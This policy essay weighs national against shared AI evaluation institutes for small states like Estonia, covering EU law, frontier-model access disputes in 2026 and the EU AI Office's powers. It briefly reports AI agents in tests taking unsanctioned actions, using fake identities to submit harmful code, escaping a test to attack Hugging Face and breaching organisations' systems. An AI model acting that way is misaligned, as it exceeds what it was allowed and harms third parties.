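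Sharing could also annoy the American government. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. According to the draft, a signatory can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is a Chinese-led organisation, but a joint institute that published awkward findings about American models might also count as such an initiative. Reuters, which reported on the draft, couldn't determine whether the department would ever send it.

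### Why a shared report needs readers at home

The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed the idea of absorptive capacity in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that a firm's research produces findings and also keeps its people skilled enough to use the findings of others.

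They had put the idea into a formula a year earlier, in *Innovation and Learning*. Simplified, it is z = M + γS, where z is what a firm ends up knowing, M is its own research, S is the outside research it could draw on, and γ is its absorptive capacity, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with M.

For a state, M is the value of its own unit's work, S is the value of the shared body's work, and γ is the fraction of S that the state gets. As an invented example, suppose S is 100 and M is 2. If the unit raises γ to 0.6, the state gets 2 + 60 = 62. If the state has no unit and γ is 0.05, it gets 5. A unit can therefore be worth having even if its own tests are almost worthless.

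Cohen and Levinthal also argued that skill accumulates, so a firm that drops out of a fast-moving field may never catch up. The same applies to states in AI evaluation, where results go out of date within about a year. They added that a firm needs more skill to use outside knowledge that doesn't fit its needs. A state relying on a shared body has this problem too, because the body doesn't write its reports for particular national users, such as Estonian hospitals.

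The comparison with companies isn't perfect, because a shared body wants its members to understand its reports, whereas a firm's rivals don't want it to understand their research. The shared body can write plainly, answer questions and lend staff, all of which raise γ at no cost to the member. But this doesn't help a member check the reports. If the shared body makes a mistake, or plays down a danger because a large member wants it to, someone outside the body has to be able to notice.

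The same theory is also an argument against a unit that only reads others' research. If people stay skilled by doing research, the staff in Tallinn have to run some tests themselves, including second-rate ones from which UK AISI learns nothing new.

### The smallest useful national unit

The number of people needed depends on what the government expects from them. Here is a rough estimate for a state that gets its main evaluations from a shared body.

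| Work | Assumption | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking reports against the logs | 20 evaluations, 5 days each | 100 |
| Working out with hospitals, banks and grid operators what a finding means for them | 6 findings, 15 days each | 90 |
| Running its own tests, for example of safeguards in Estonian | 4 tests, 20 days each | 80 |
| Representing the state in the shared body | About 5 days a month | 60 |
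| Briefing ministers and rehearsing emergencies | About 4 days a month | 50 |

That makes 380 days. If the staff spend another fifth of their time keeping up with the field, the total is 475 days, or 2.3 people working 210 days each. Three people could manage in a normal year, but they can hardly cover hacking, biology and statistics, and when one resigns the unit loses a third of its staff. Five would be safer, with at least two cleared to talk to the intelligence service and named contacts in the health and cyber agencies.

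Five people at €120,000 each, plus €200,000 for computing and secure equipment, would cost €800,000 a year, or about 57 cents per Estonian. A government could test whether they were good enough by giving them an old evaluation report with the caveats removed and counting how many they put back.

### What EU law leaves to the member states

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work, and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

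The AI Office can still test whether a model helps hackers or people who want to make biological weapons, because the act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security and a model on general sale isn't a military system. But the office can't make Estonia describe the weak points in its grid, or make an intelligence agency explain what a hostile group can do. It may find that a model can break into a certain industrial controller without knowing how many Estonian substations use that controller or who would want to attack them. A member that relies on the AI Office alone therefore leaves undone a job that the treaty makes its sole responsibility.

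The national security exception is narrower than it sounds. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telephone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government doesn't escape EU law just by invoking national security. The court applied EU law to duties that governments had placed on private telecoms companies. Estonia's agencies can surely test a model on their own machines. But if Estonia ordered an American developer to hand over a model, the developer could cite that case to argue that Estonia was regulating a company, which is the Commission's job. It's uncertain who would win.

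Members can still choose to work together on matters that are their sole responsibility. Tallinn already hosts the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited centre that allied and partner states staff and fund together.

### A flaw in one member's power grid

If ten states shared an institute, its testers might find that a new model can take over a controller used in most Estonian substations, a few Latvian ones and almost none elsewhere. They would then have to decide whom to tell first.

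Telling all ten governments at once gives nine of them a working attack on Estonia's grid before anyone has repaired the flaw. Some may have intelligence agencies that would rather use a flaw than fix it. In *Cut Off* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raises the possibility that the American National Security Agency (NSA) might want to know which secret flaws a new model can find so that it can exploit them before everyone repairs them. By most accounts, the NSA had known for years about the flaw that a worm used in 2017. The worm disrupted hospitals across England and spread to over 200,000 computers worldwide, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

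The manufacturer needs to know early, because only it can repair the controller. The developer could train the model to refuse such attacks, which would protect everyone, but it is an American company, so if it is told early, the US government might learn of the flaw before the Latvian government does. A sensible order would be to tell Estonia and the manufacturer immediately, Latvia within a day or two, the developer as soon as the two affected states agree, and everyone else once a repair exists. Estonia shouldn't be able to veto the warning to Latvia, which has its own substations to protect.

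The members would have to agree on the order in which they are told of findings before the institute found anything, because afterwards each would favour the order that suited it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial model. A manufacturer must report a flaw that attackers are already exploiting to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The team normally passes the report to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, but can delay this on security grounds. Chatham House would like the Network to share threat information and support cross-border response teams in a crisis, though it notes that the Network "is not designed for political action".

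If Estonia had its own institute, it would be the first to know what the institute found, but the institute would find less than a shared one. Suppose a small national institute has a 10% chance of finding this flaw and the shared one has an 80% chance. Estonia is then more likely to get a timely warning by sharing, as long as the shared institute, having found the flaw, would warn it promptly more than one time in eight. Estonia also has to weigh the harm that other governments could do with the knowledge, which is small if only Latvia hears early and could be large if all nine do.

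### The host elects a new government

Suppose the country hosting the shared institute changes government. The new ministers want the institute to work on their own country's defence, and they drop the tests of biological risk that the other nine members care about.

The American institute went through a milder version of this in 2025, when it became CAISI under a new president. *AISI international comparison*, a post on the personal blog hey.paris, argues that the American institute "collapsed because it existed at executive discretion" and that an Australian institute would need a basis in law. Its emphasis did change with the president, but the American institute still has a budget, so "collapsed" is too strong.

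How much the other members lose when the host's government changes depends on who owns the institute. If it belongs to the host and the others only use its results, they lose whatever the new government cancels and have no remedy. Every state that relies on UK AISI is in this position. If all ten states founded the institute by treaty, the host has one vote among ten and can't give it orders, though it could still refuse visas and security clearances or withhold its contribution. A new Belgian government couldn't redirect the EU AI Office just because the office is in Brussels. That would take a change in the Commission's priorities or in the law, and Estonia has a small say in both.

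Plans for joint AI development address the same danger. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a way that a defector can't reverse. He would also spread the work over several cities, so that less of it depends on any one jurisdiction. Brookings suggests requiring a supermajority for large allocations, so that no single member can dominate or hold out. An evaluation institute could copy these protections cheaply. It could keep its test suites and logs at two sites in different countries and let every member take a copy when it leaves. Members would then have about a year to find another host before the tests went out of date.

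A national institute is no safer than a shared one. The next Estonian government could close an Estonian institute, and no other government would have a vote on it. Estonian voters could at least punish their own government for this, which they can't do to a foreign one.

### What this kind of sovereignty can buy

A national institute that needs permission to test foreign models is only formally sovereign. It has its own budget and minister, but a developer can end its work by withdrawing permission. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) finds a similar gap in the "sovereign AI" that the US government offers its partners. Those partners decide how to configure the systems and what rules apply, but the underlying chips, models and cloud services remain American or under American control.

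Brookings starts from the concern that relying on American or Chinese AI could leave a state's formal sovereignty "superficially intact" while the state loses practical control. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which states pool whatever needs scale, including testing, and keep control over applications, language and use in particular sectors. It doesn't recommend self-sufficiency, because five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, while spending on national projects is often in the low billions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly emphasizes agency, which it defines as the capacity to make one's own choices while depending on others.

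On this view, a smaller state that shares an evaluator gives up very little that it really had. But Brookings gives testing one word in its list of things to pool, and most of the article is about robots, factories and public procurement. Brookings doesn't explain how a pooled evaluator would get an American model that Washington wanted to hold back. It points out that the American chip industry depends on machines and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but advises them not to use this as leverage. It hopes that mutual dependence will restrain both sides, but that dependence didn't protect those who lost access in June.

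Leicht has the opposite complaint, that measures like these achieve too little. The argument in *The Moonshot* has two premises, that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that the US government is too volatile to rely on. If both are true, a state that wants sovereignty needs its own frontier model, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". He estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for chips and data centres. He also writes that he and other critics of the conclusion dispute the premises, and that none of this will actually happen. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

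An evaluation institute fails Leicht's test, because even measuring a model perfectly would do nothing to stop Washington from cutting off access to it. But a state builds an institute to help it find out what others could do to it with the model, not to replace the model. A state without a frontier model needs to know what others could do with one at least as much as a state that has its own.

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026) is a more direct challenge. He argues that smaller states can't steer development in the United States, because a developer that finds a foreign rule too annoying can enlist the American government against it. He thinks they should work on deployment and on defences against misuse instead. If he is right, an institute meant to make developers change their models is a poor investment, while a unit that helps hospitals find and repair their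 weaknesses is a good one. UK AISI is a partial counterexample, because companies repair safeguards after it breaks them, though no law requires them to. They would probably give a tenth institute less attention.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* (2026) is more useful for deciding which dependencies are worth spending money to avoid. An exporter of AI can overcharge a country, restrict its supply or cut it off. Several vendors protect against overcharging, and several sources of computing power protect against restricted supply. A cutoff is much harder to guard against. Leicht suggests secure infrastructure for the most sensitive uses and a weaker model from a reliable ally as a fallback.

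An evaluator can likewise test models from several developers, so that one refusal doesn't stop its work, and keep its own copies of shared tests in case a partner leaves. If it lost access to every closed frontier model, it could still test the best open-weight models and treat the results as a lower bound on what an attacker with a better model could do.

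## Who gets access to the models

A state can test an open-weight model whenever it likes, but it can test a closed frontier model only if the developer gives it access. Supporters of sharing argue that a joint institute would have more bargaining power with developers, a benefit even if sharing saved no money. Developers give access to testers who offer something in return, such as expertise that helps them repair the model, a large market, secure handling of their secrets, or a legal power to penalize refusal. An institute shared by ten or 27 states can offer more of these than Estonia can alone, so sharing should give Estonia access to more models.

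Chatham House similarly suggests that countries negotiating as a bloc can appeal to two interests they share with the big AI companies, which need their trust as customers and don't want cyberattacks to disrupt the systems everyone uses. The alternative is for each country to align itself with the United States or China and offer an American or Chinese company public data, energy or preferential treatment. Chatham House accepts that this can bring security but says it doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

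When states share an institute, they offer developers a larger market, but not necessarily more of the other things developers want. Expertise increases only if the institute can hire good people, which the AI Office has found difficult. Legal power increases only if legislation provides it, and security usually gets worse. A group of small states outside the EU would therefore offer a developer a larger market and perhaps a better team, at a somewhat higher security risk.

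The argument also takes for granted that the developer is free to choose its testers. That was roughly true until June 2026.

### Spring 2026: developers choose their testers

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 organisations it didn't name, so they could repair their own systems. UK AISI could test the model. The European Commission, however, had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by May without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided a journalist's question about whether it had asked for access.

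Expertise is the obvious explanation for why Britain got access before the Commission, even though the EU is a larger market with more than six times as many people. UK AISI had already been helping Anthropic for some time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that government researchers received models at several stages of development, tried to get around early safeguards, and gave Anthropic findings that it used to improve them.

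But Britain differs from the Commission in other ways. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator, whereas UK AISI can't fine anyone. Britain's intelligence services also work unusually closely with America's, which may have reassured Anthropic and Washington.

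Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) didn't get access to Mythos Preview either. In April its president said the agency hadn't been able to test the model but had learned something about how it works by talking to the developers, according to ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic*. The BSI is an established technical agency in a country with more people than Britain, and developers had little reason to fear it because it won't be the main enforcer of the AI Act there. So a large market and general skill in cybersecurity weren't enough to get access. The BSI lacked both UK AISI's record of testing frontier models and Britain's ties to American intelligence, and this case doesn't establish which mattered more.

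The German government seems to have concluded that it needed more expertise. In June its National Security Council decided to set up an AI institute, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, named the British institute as an example to follow, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. He wants world-class experts at the German institute to test models such as Mythos quickly. The institute will start as a virtual body that draws on the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The Bundesnetzagentur is to be the main enforcer of the AI Act in Germany, so developers who are wary of the AI Office may also be wary of the new institute.

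OpenAI was more forthcoming than Anthropic. In May it voluntarily offered the Commission access to its new hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, although the EU had no power to demand access until 2 August. OpenAI may have wanted goodwill from a large market whose regulator would soon have that power, and Anthropic's caution made it easy for OpenAI to look cooperative. Regnier used the contrast, calling OpenAI's offer "an ideal outcome" for the Anthropic talks as well.

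In the spring, market size probably helped the Commission get several meetings with Anthropic and an offer from OpenAI. But Britain, with a much smaller market and a much better testing team, got access to the model that had caused widespread concern.

In late May, after lobbying from Brussels, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported in early June that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed US government permission to share the model, so the EU had taken the matter up with Washington.

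### Washington takes over

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. RUSI objects that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and that the US government sees the models before any other "trusted partner". Foreign testers therefore can't tell in advance which models they will have to wait for.

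Ten days later, on 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, for "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier. One reason for the order was a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because sorting them by nationality would have been difficult.

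Nothing a tester could offer a developer helped against this order, because the developer no longer had a choice. It made no exception for allies, large markets or skilled testers. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian, but according to RUSI they didn't discuss the order.

The US government then tightened its control over other models. By the end of June it had asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI would now release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. In July, unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted models. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White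 House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

Developers have good reasons to cooperate with their home government whether or not the law requires it. RUSI points out that giving the US government early access can help a company win contracts, and that a company the government has labelled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse. Smaller states can't offer or threaten anything comparable.

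Britain had better access than the EU that summer. Ticong notes that after the American review, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, but UK AISI could still test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating over what kind of access it would get.

In September Britain lost this advantage. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations and withheld it from UK AISI. The institute stated in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express. At about the same time, on 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the older Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports.

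UK AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the new model. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but its extra safeguards block sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, so it is a poor guide to what the model can do in those fields. UK AISI also missed the period before release, when Anthropic could most easily have acted on its findings.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Waiting is better than being refused, but these models were already public,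 so UK AISI had missed its chance to test them before release.

Under such a policy, foreign testers' wait depends on how fast the American testers work. CAISI is the obvious candidate for the job, but it is in poor shape. An AP report, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, describes staff departures and the lack of a permanent head. Two former officials also told AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI does these reviews, smaller states have a direct interest in Congress giving it more money.

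### Access since October

The British setback was fairly short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request to developers. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to questions about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said he was "very confident" that Britain "will be able to test" the latest models, which suggests that it did not yet have access to all of them. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

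By early December, OpenAI had confirmed that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the tested models lacked the public versions' safeguards against hacking. UK AISI was therefore again getting at least one American developer's models early and without those safeguards, though this doesn't show that it ever received Mythos 5.1.

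ENISA also got access faster, receiving GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*, compared with three months for Mythos 5. The EU's market was the same size in both cases, so market size doesn't explain the gap. The cause may be differences between the developers, the June directive (which covered only Anthropic's models), or the EU's new powers (which were already in force when OpenAI launched Astra).

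It's hard to tell how much the AI Act helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5. Punto Informatico presents the access as one of the first practical uses of the Act's powers over the riskiest models. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement", and Anthropic had made its offer more than two months before the Commission could demand access. The new powers may have sped up the final weeks of negotiation, but the White House also eased its restrictions during the summer.

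Germany's position had hardly changed. In July, a digital ministry spokesman was still insisting that European companies and security authorities must have access to the leading models, and admitted that they had not always had it (Rinke, 2026, *Bundesregierung*). In late October, the BSI was in contact with Anthropic but had still not tested Mythos itself, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises the government's answers to parliament. By then, ENISA had been testing Mythos 5 for at least six weeks. Evidently, a shared body's access to a model does not automatically extend to its members' own agencies.

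These delays matter because a flaw that one model finds can become an urgent problem for everyone. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. An agency that first sees a model three months after its release has lost three months it could have used to prepare for attacks that exploit such flaws.

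### Two permissions instead of one

Since June 2026, a foreign tester has needed both a willing developer and no objection from the developer's home state. The chance of access is therefore the probability that the developer is willing, multiplied by the probability that the home state then allows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 20% chance of being willing to work with a small state alone and a 60% chance with a shared body, and that the home state would allow access half the time in either case. Sharing would then triple the chance of access from 10% to 30%, but a state that ignored the possibility of Washington objecting would expect 60%.

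The bargaining argument depends on whether p is the same for a shared body as for a single state. The US government may trust an old ally more than an institute with staff from 27 countries, including some with which it has weaker relations. In the example, if p for the shared body fell below one in six, the small state would do better to ask alone.

Britain seems to have got the September request reversed within about three weeks by talking to Washington on its own. The EU had to wait about three months after the June directive for Mythos 5. The two restrictions were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't support the idea that a bloc bargains better with the United States than one trusted ally does. Estonia is also a NATO ally, but it can't simply copy Britain because it has no testing record to offer and much less to trade.

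### Why developers and home states want few testers

Developers and home states also have reasons to limit the total number of testers. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n organisations leaks is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is almost 10% for ten organisations and about 18% for twenty. The developer gets most of the benefit of outside testing from the first one or two good testers, but each additional tester adds to the risk.

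The 1% is invented, and the harm depends on what leaks. Testers who use the model over the internet can't leak the weights. They could leak a password to a version without safeguards, which the developer can cancel, or a method of defeating the safeguards, which is much harder to take back. The Decoder reports that when Politico asked the Commission in May how it would protect any access it received, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. That answer is unlikely to reassure a developer.

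Tests themselves can also go wrong. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. Ticong reports that in one case an agent used invented identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. If ten institutes each repeated the 122 runs under the same conditions, about 100 of the 1,220 runs would include an unsanctioned action.

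Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after this episode, and it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI a few weeks later. Its reason for withholding the model isn't public and may be unrelated to the episode. Still, a developer that has just investigated one tester's runs has an obvious reason not to give nine more testers access.

Repeated requests also take up the developer's time. Each tester needs an agreement, a special version of the model and engineers to answer questions. If this took five working days per tester (another invented figure), twenty testers would use 100 days of skilled staff time shortly before a release, when the developer can least spare it. The twentieth tester would probably report something that others had already found.

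A home state has the same worries about leaks and some reasons of its own. Mint reports that the US government is said to oppose sharing Mythos with foreign governments because it wants to stay ahead in AI. Leicht suspects that it also wants its own agencies to learn about new software flaws first.

These reasons strengthen the case for a shared institute. If ten states each get access to a model and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the developer faces a total leak risk of almost 10%. With one shared institute, the risk would be 1%, or 5% if that institute were five times as likely to leak as a national one. But the risk is lower only if the members leave the model and the sensitive results to the institute's own staff. If every member gets a login and a copy of the logs, there are again ten places where something could leak.

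The members, however, need those logs to judge the findings for themselves. As a compromise, national staff could read the logs at the institute and take home only their notes and the data the developer has cleared. Estonia could then check a finding without the developer having to trust another computer system in Tallinn.

### The risk of a single access point

If ten states rely on one institute for access, a single decision can cut off all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's home country bans all foreign testing of a new model. If it doesn't, each access point still has an independent 20% chance of closing, for example because the developer refuses access or because of a dispute between the host country and the United States. With one access point, the group's probability of losing access is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. With two, the probability of losing both is 0.1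 + 0.9 × 0.2², or about 14%. A third lowers this to about 11%, but adding more cannot bring it below 10% because a ban would close them all.

On these figures, a second access point is well worth having, since it would raise the developer's leak risk by only about one percentage point. A fifth would not be worth having. This fits the earlier conclusion that a group of states should have two or three independent evaluators.

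Britain and the EU already provide something like two access points. In the spring, UK AISI was testing Mythos Preview while the Commission was still asking for access. In September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra while UK AISI waited for newer models. Estonia benefits only if both share their findings with it. The second access point would not help if the US government issued another order like the one of 12 June, which applied to every foreign national at once.

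### Open-weight models as an exception

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor its home state can stop others from testing it. Limiting the number of testers no longer prevents leaks, because the model is already public. States therefore don't need to bargain together for access to such models, and would share the testing only to save money and staff.

The value of testing open-weight models depends on how capable they are. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. RUSI agrees that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed sharply, but thinks closed models are still better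 at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. These judgements are compatible if the gap is small on ordinary tasks and larger on the hardest ones. In that case, a state that tested only open-weight models would learn a good deal about ordinary attacks but underestimate the worst ones.

Testing a slightly weaker model is still useful for defence, because most criminals can't get Mythos 5.1 either. They can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so testing that model shows fairly directly what they can do. Some attackers use closed models, however. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial one in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. To learn about attacks like this, a state needs UK AISI or ENISA, or its own access to closed models.

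Using open-weight models also gives many governments outside the United States and China a more immediate reason to test them. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore needs to know how Qwen behaves in Malay and Tamil, and it would be unwise to expect the UK or the EU to find out.

Open weights don't give a state early warning, though. The state gets the model on the same day as attackers, so its tests can help hospitals and power companies prepare but can't lead to changes before release. States could also lose access to new models. If Alibaba or Moonshot kept its next model closed, or Beijing restricted exports as Washington did in June, states could still run the old models but would learn less and less from them about new threats.

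Until then, a new institute can practise on open-weight models. Germany's institute can start testing them without Anthropic's permission, and if it publishes good work, it will have the kind of testing record that the BSI lacked in April.

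## The EU AI Office as a shared evaluator for 27 states

UK AISI and Germany's BSI can test a closed model only if its developer agrees. The EU AI Office can demand access, and the European Commission, which the Office is part of, can fine a developer that refuses. The Office has had this power since 2 August 2026, and no other shared evaluator has it. By early December, the Office had sent developers many questions, but the Commission had not announced any compulsory model tests.

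### What the AI Act allows

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Commission assigns this work to the AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on those models, such as a hospital's triage software.

All providers must document their models. If a model may pose systemic risks, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists hacking, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear incidents among these risks.

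| Article | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model | None |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| 92 | The Office can test a model or have experts test it | None |
| 93 | The Commission can request safeguards, or have a model restricted or withdrawn | None |
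| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider | None |

### An evaluation under Article 92

Suppose a model already on sale in Europe is unusually good at attacking industrial controllers. The Office can act on its own initiative, or others can raise the problem. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A company that builds products on the model can complain, a national authority can ask the Commission to act, and people who work with the developer can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

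The AI Office would normally ask the developer for documents first. It can also hold what the AI Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the developer explains its internal tests and safeguards. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, the Office may test the model. It can also test without requesting documents first if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

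Before testing, the Office has to consult the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. The Commission can leave the testing to the Office's staff or appoint independent experts, including members of the panel.

The Commission then sends the developer a request for access, with its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines. Article 92 covers access through the developer's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover a version of the model without safeguards, and it might even cover the weights. But the article mentions neither, so a developer could contest both in court. Testers would learn little from source code without the weights.

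If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A developer that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can reply to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

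None of this would secure access if the US government forbade a developer to give it to foreigners, as it did in June. The Commission could fine the company for obeying its own government, or force the model off the European market, but it still couldn't run the test.

### What Estonia can ask for, see and influence

Estonia can't start an evaluation itself, but under Article 88(2) its market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, may ask the Commission to use its powers. The request must be necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work under the act, which is to supervise AI products on the Estonian market. An interior ministry worried about the power grid would have to go through this authority and explain how its concern relates to product supervision.

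An authority that is investigating a high-risk product, such as software that ranks job applicants, can also get information about the model inside it from the Office, which has 30 days to hand over whatever it considers relevant. This won't be much use for a while, because the main rules for high-risk products don't apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Estonia can already call on members of the scientific panel to support its enforcement work, possibly for a fee. A national unit of five people is unlikely to include a good virologist, so access to the panel could be very helpful.

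Many member states aren't ready to send a request to Brussels. In November, more than a year after the deadline, 16 of the 27 had still not properly designated the enforcement authority that would send one, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026), an Armenian news report. Ten of them had made a provisional choice, but Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen one at all.

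Estonia can see less. The Commission must inform the Board before it acts on an alert from the panel, and the Office must then tell the Board what measures it takes. Developers report serious incidents to the Office, and to national authorities only "as appropriate". No article entitles a member state to test logs, though the Office could choose to let cleared national staff read them in Brussels.

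Estonia and Germany each have one representative on the Board, which favors Estonia given its size, but the Board only advises. A committee of national delegates votes on the detailed rules for evaluations, and those votes are weighted partly by population. Estonia has about 0.3% of the EU's population and Germany almost 19%.

The Board also has a lot of other business. Its meeting on 18 November covered industrial AI, small businesses, self-driving vehicles, AI literacy and prohibited practices, and included a review of recent technical developments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A representative from a small ministry has to prepare for all of that, probably with very little help.

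### Four months of questions

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. By October, the Commission had confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the requests were binding and that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Some of the questions concerned copyright, so judging the Office's safety work by the number of companies would overstate it.

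The safety questions included how developers use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described both as duties under the AI Act in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the duty to use outside testers comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. The code exempts developers from this duty in some cases, including when they can't find a qualified tester. A good national institute could make it harder for developers to claim that exemption.

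The summer's accidents raised more urgent questions. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations. The Commission probably sent at least two rounds of questions about this, though accounts differ on the dates. Virkkunen told journalists that specific questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, whereas Bloomberg's unnamed sources put the first contact in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links an earlier round of requests to the same incidents and adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

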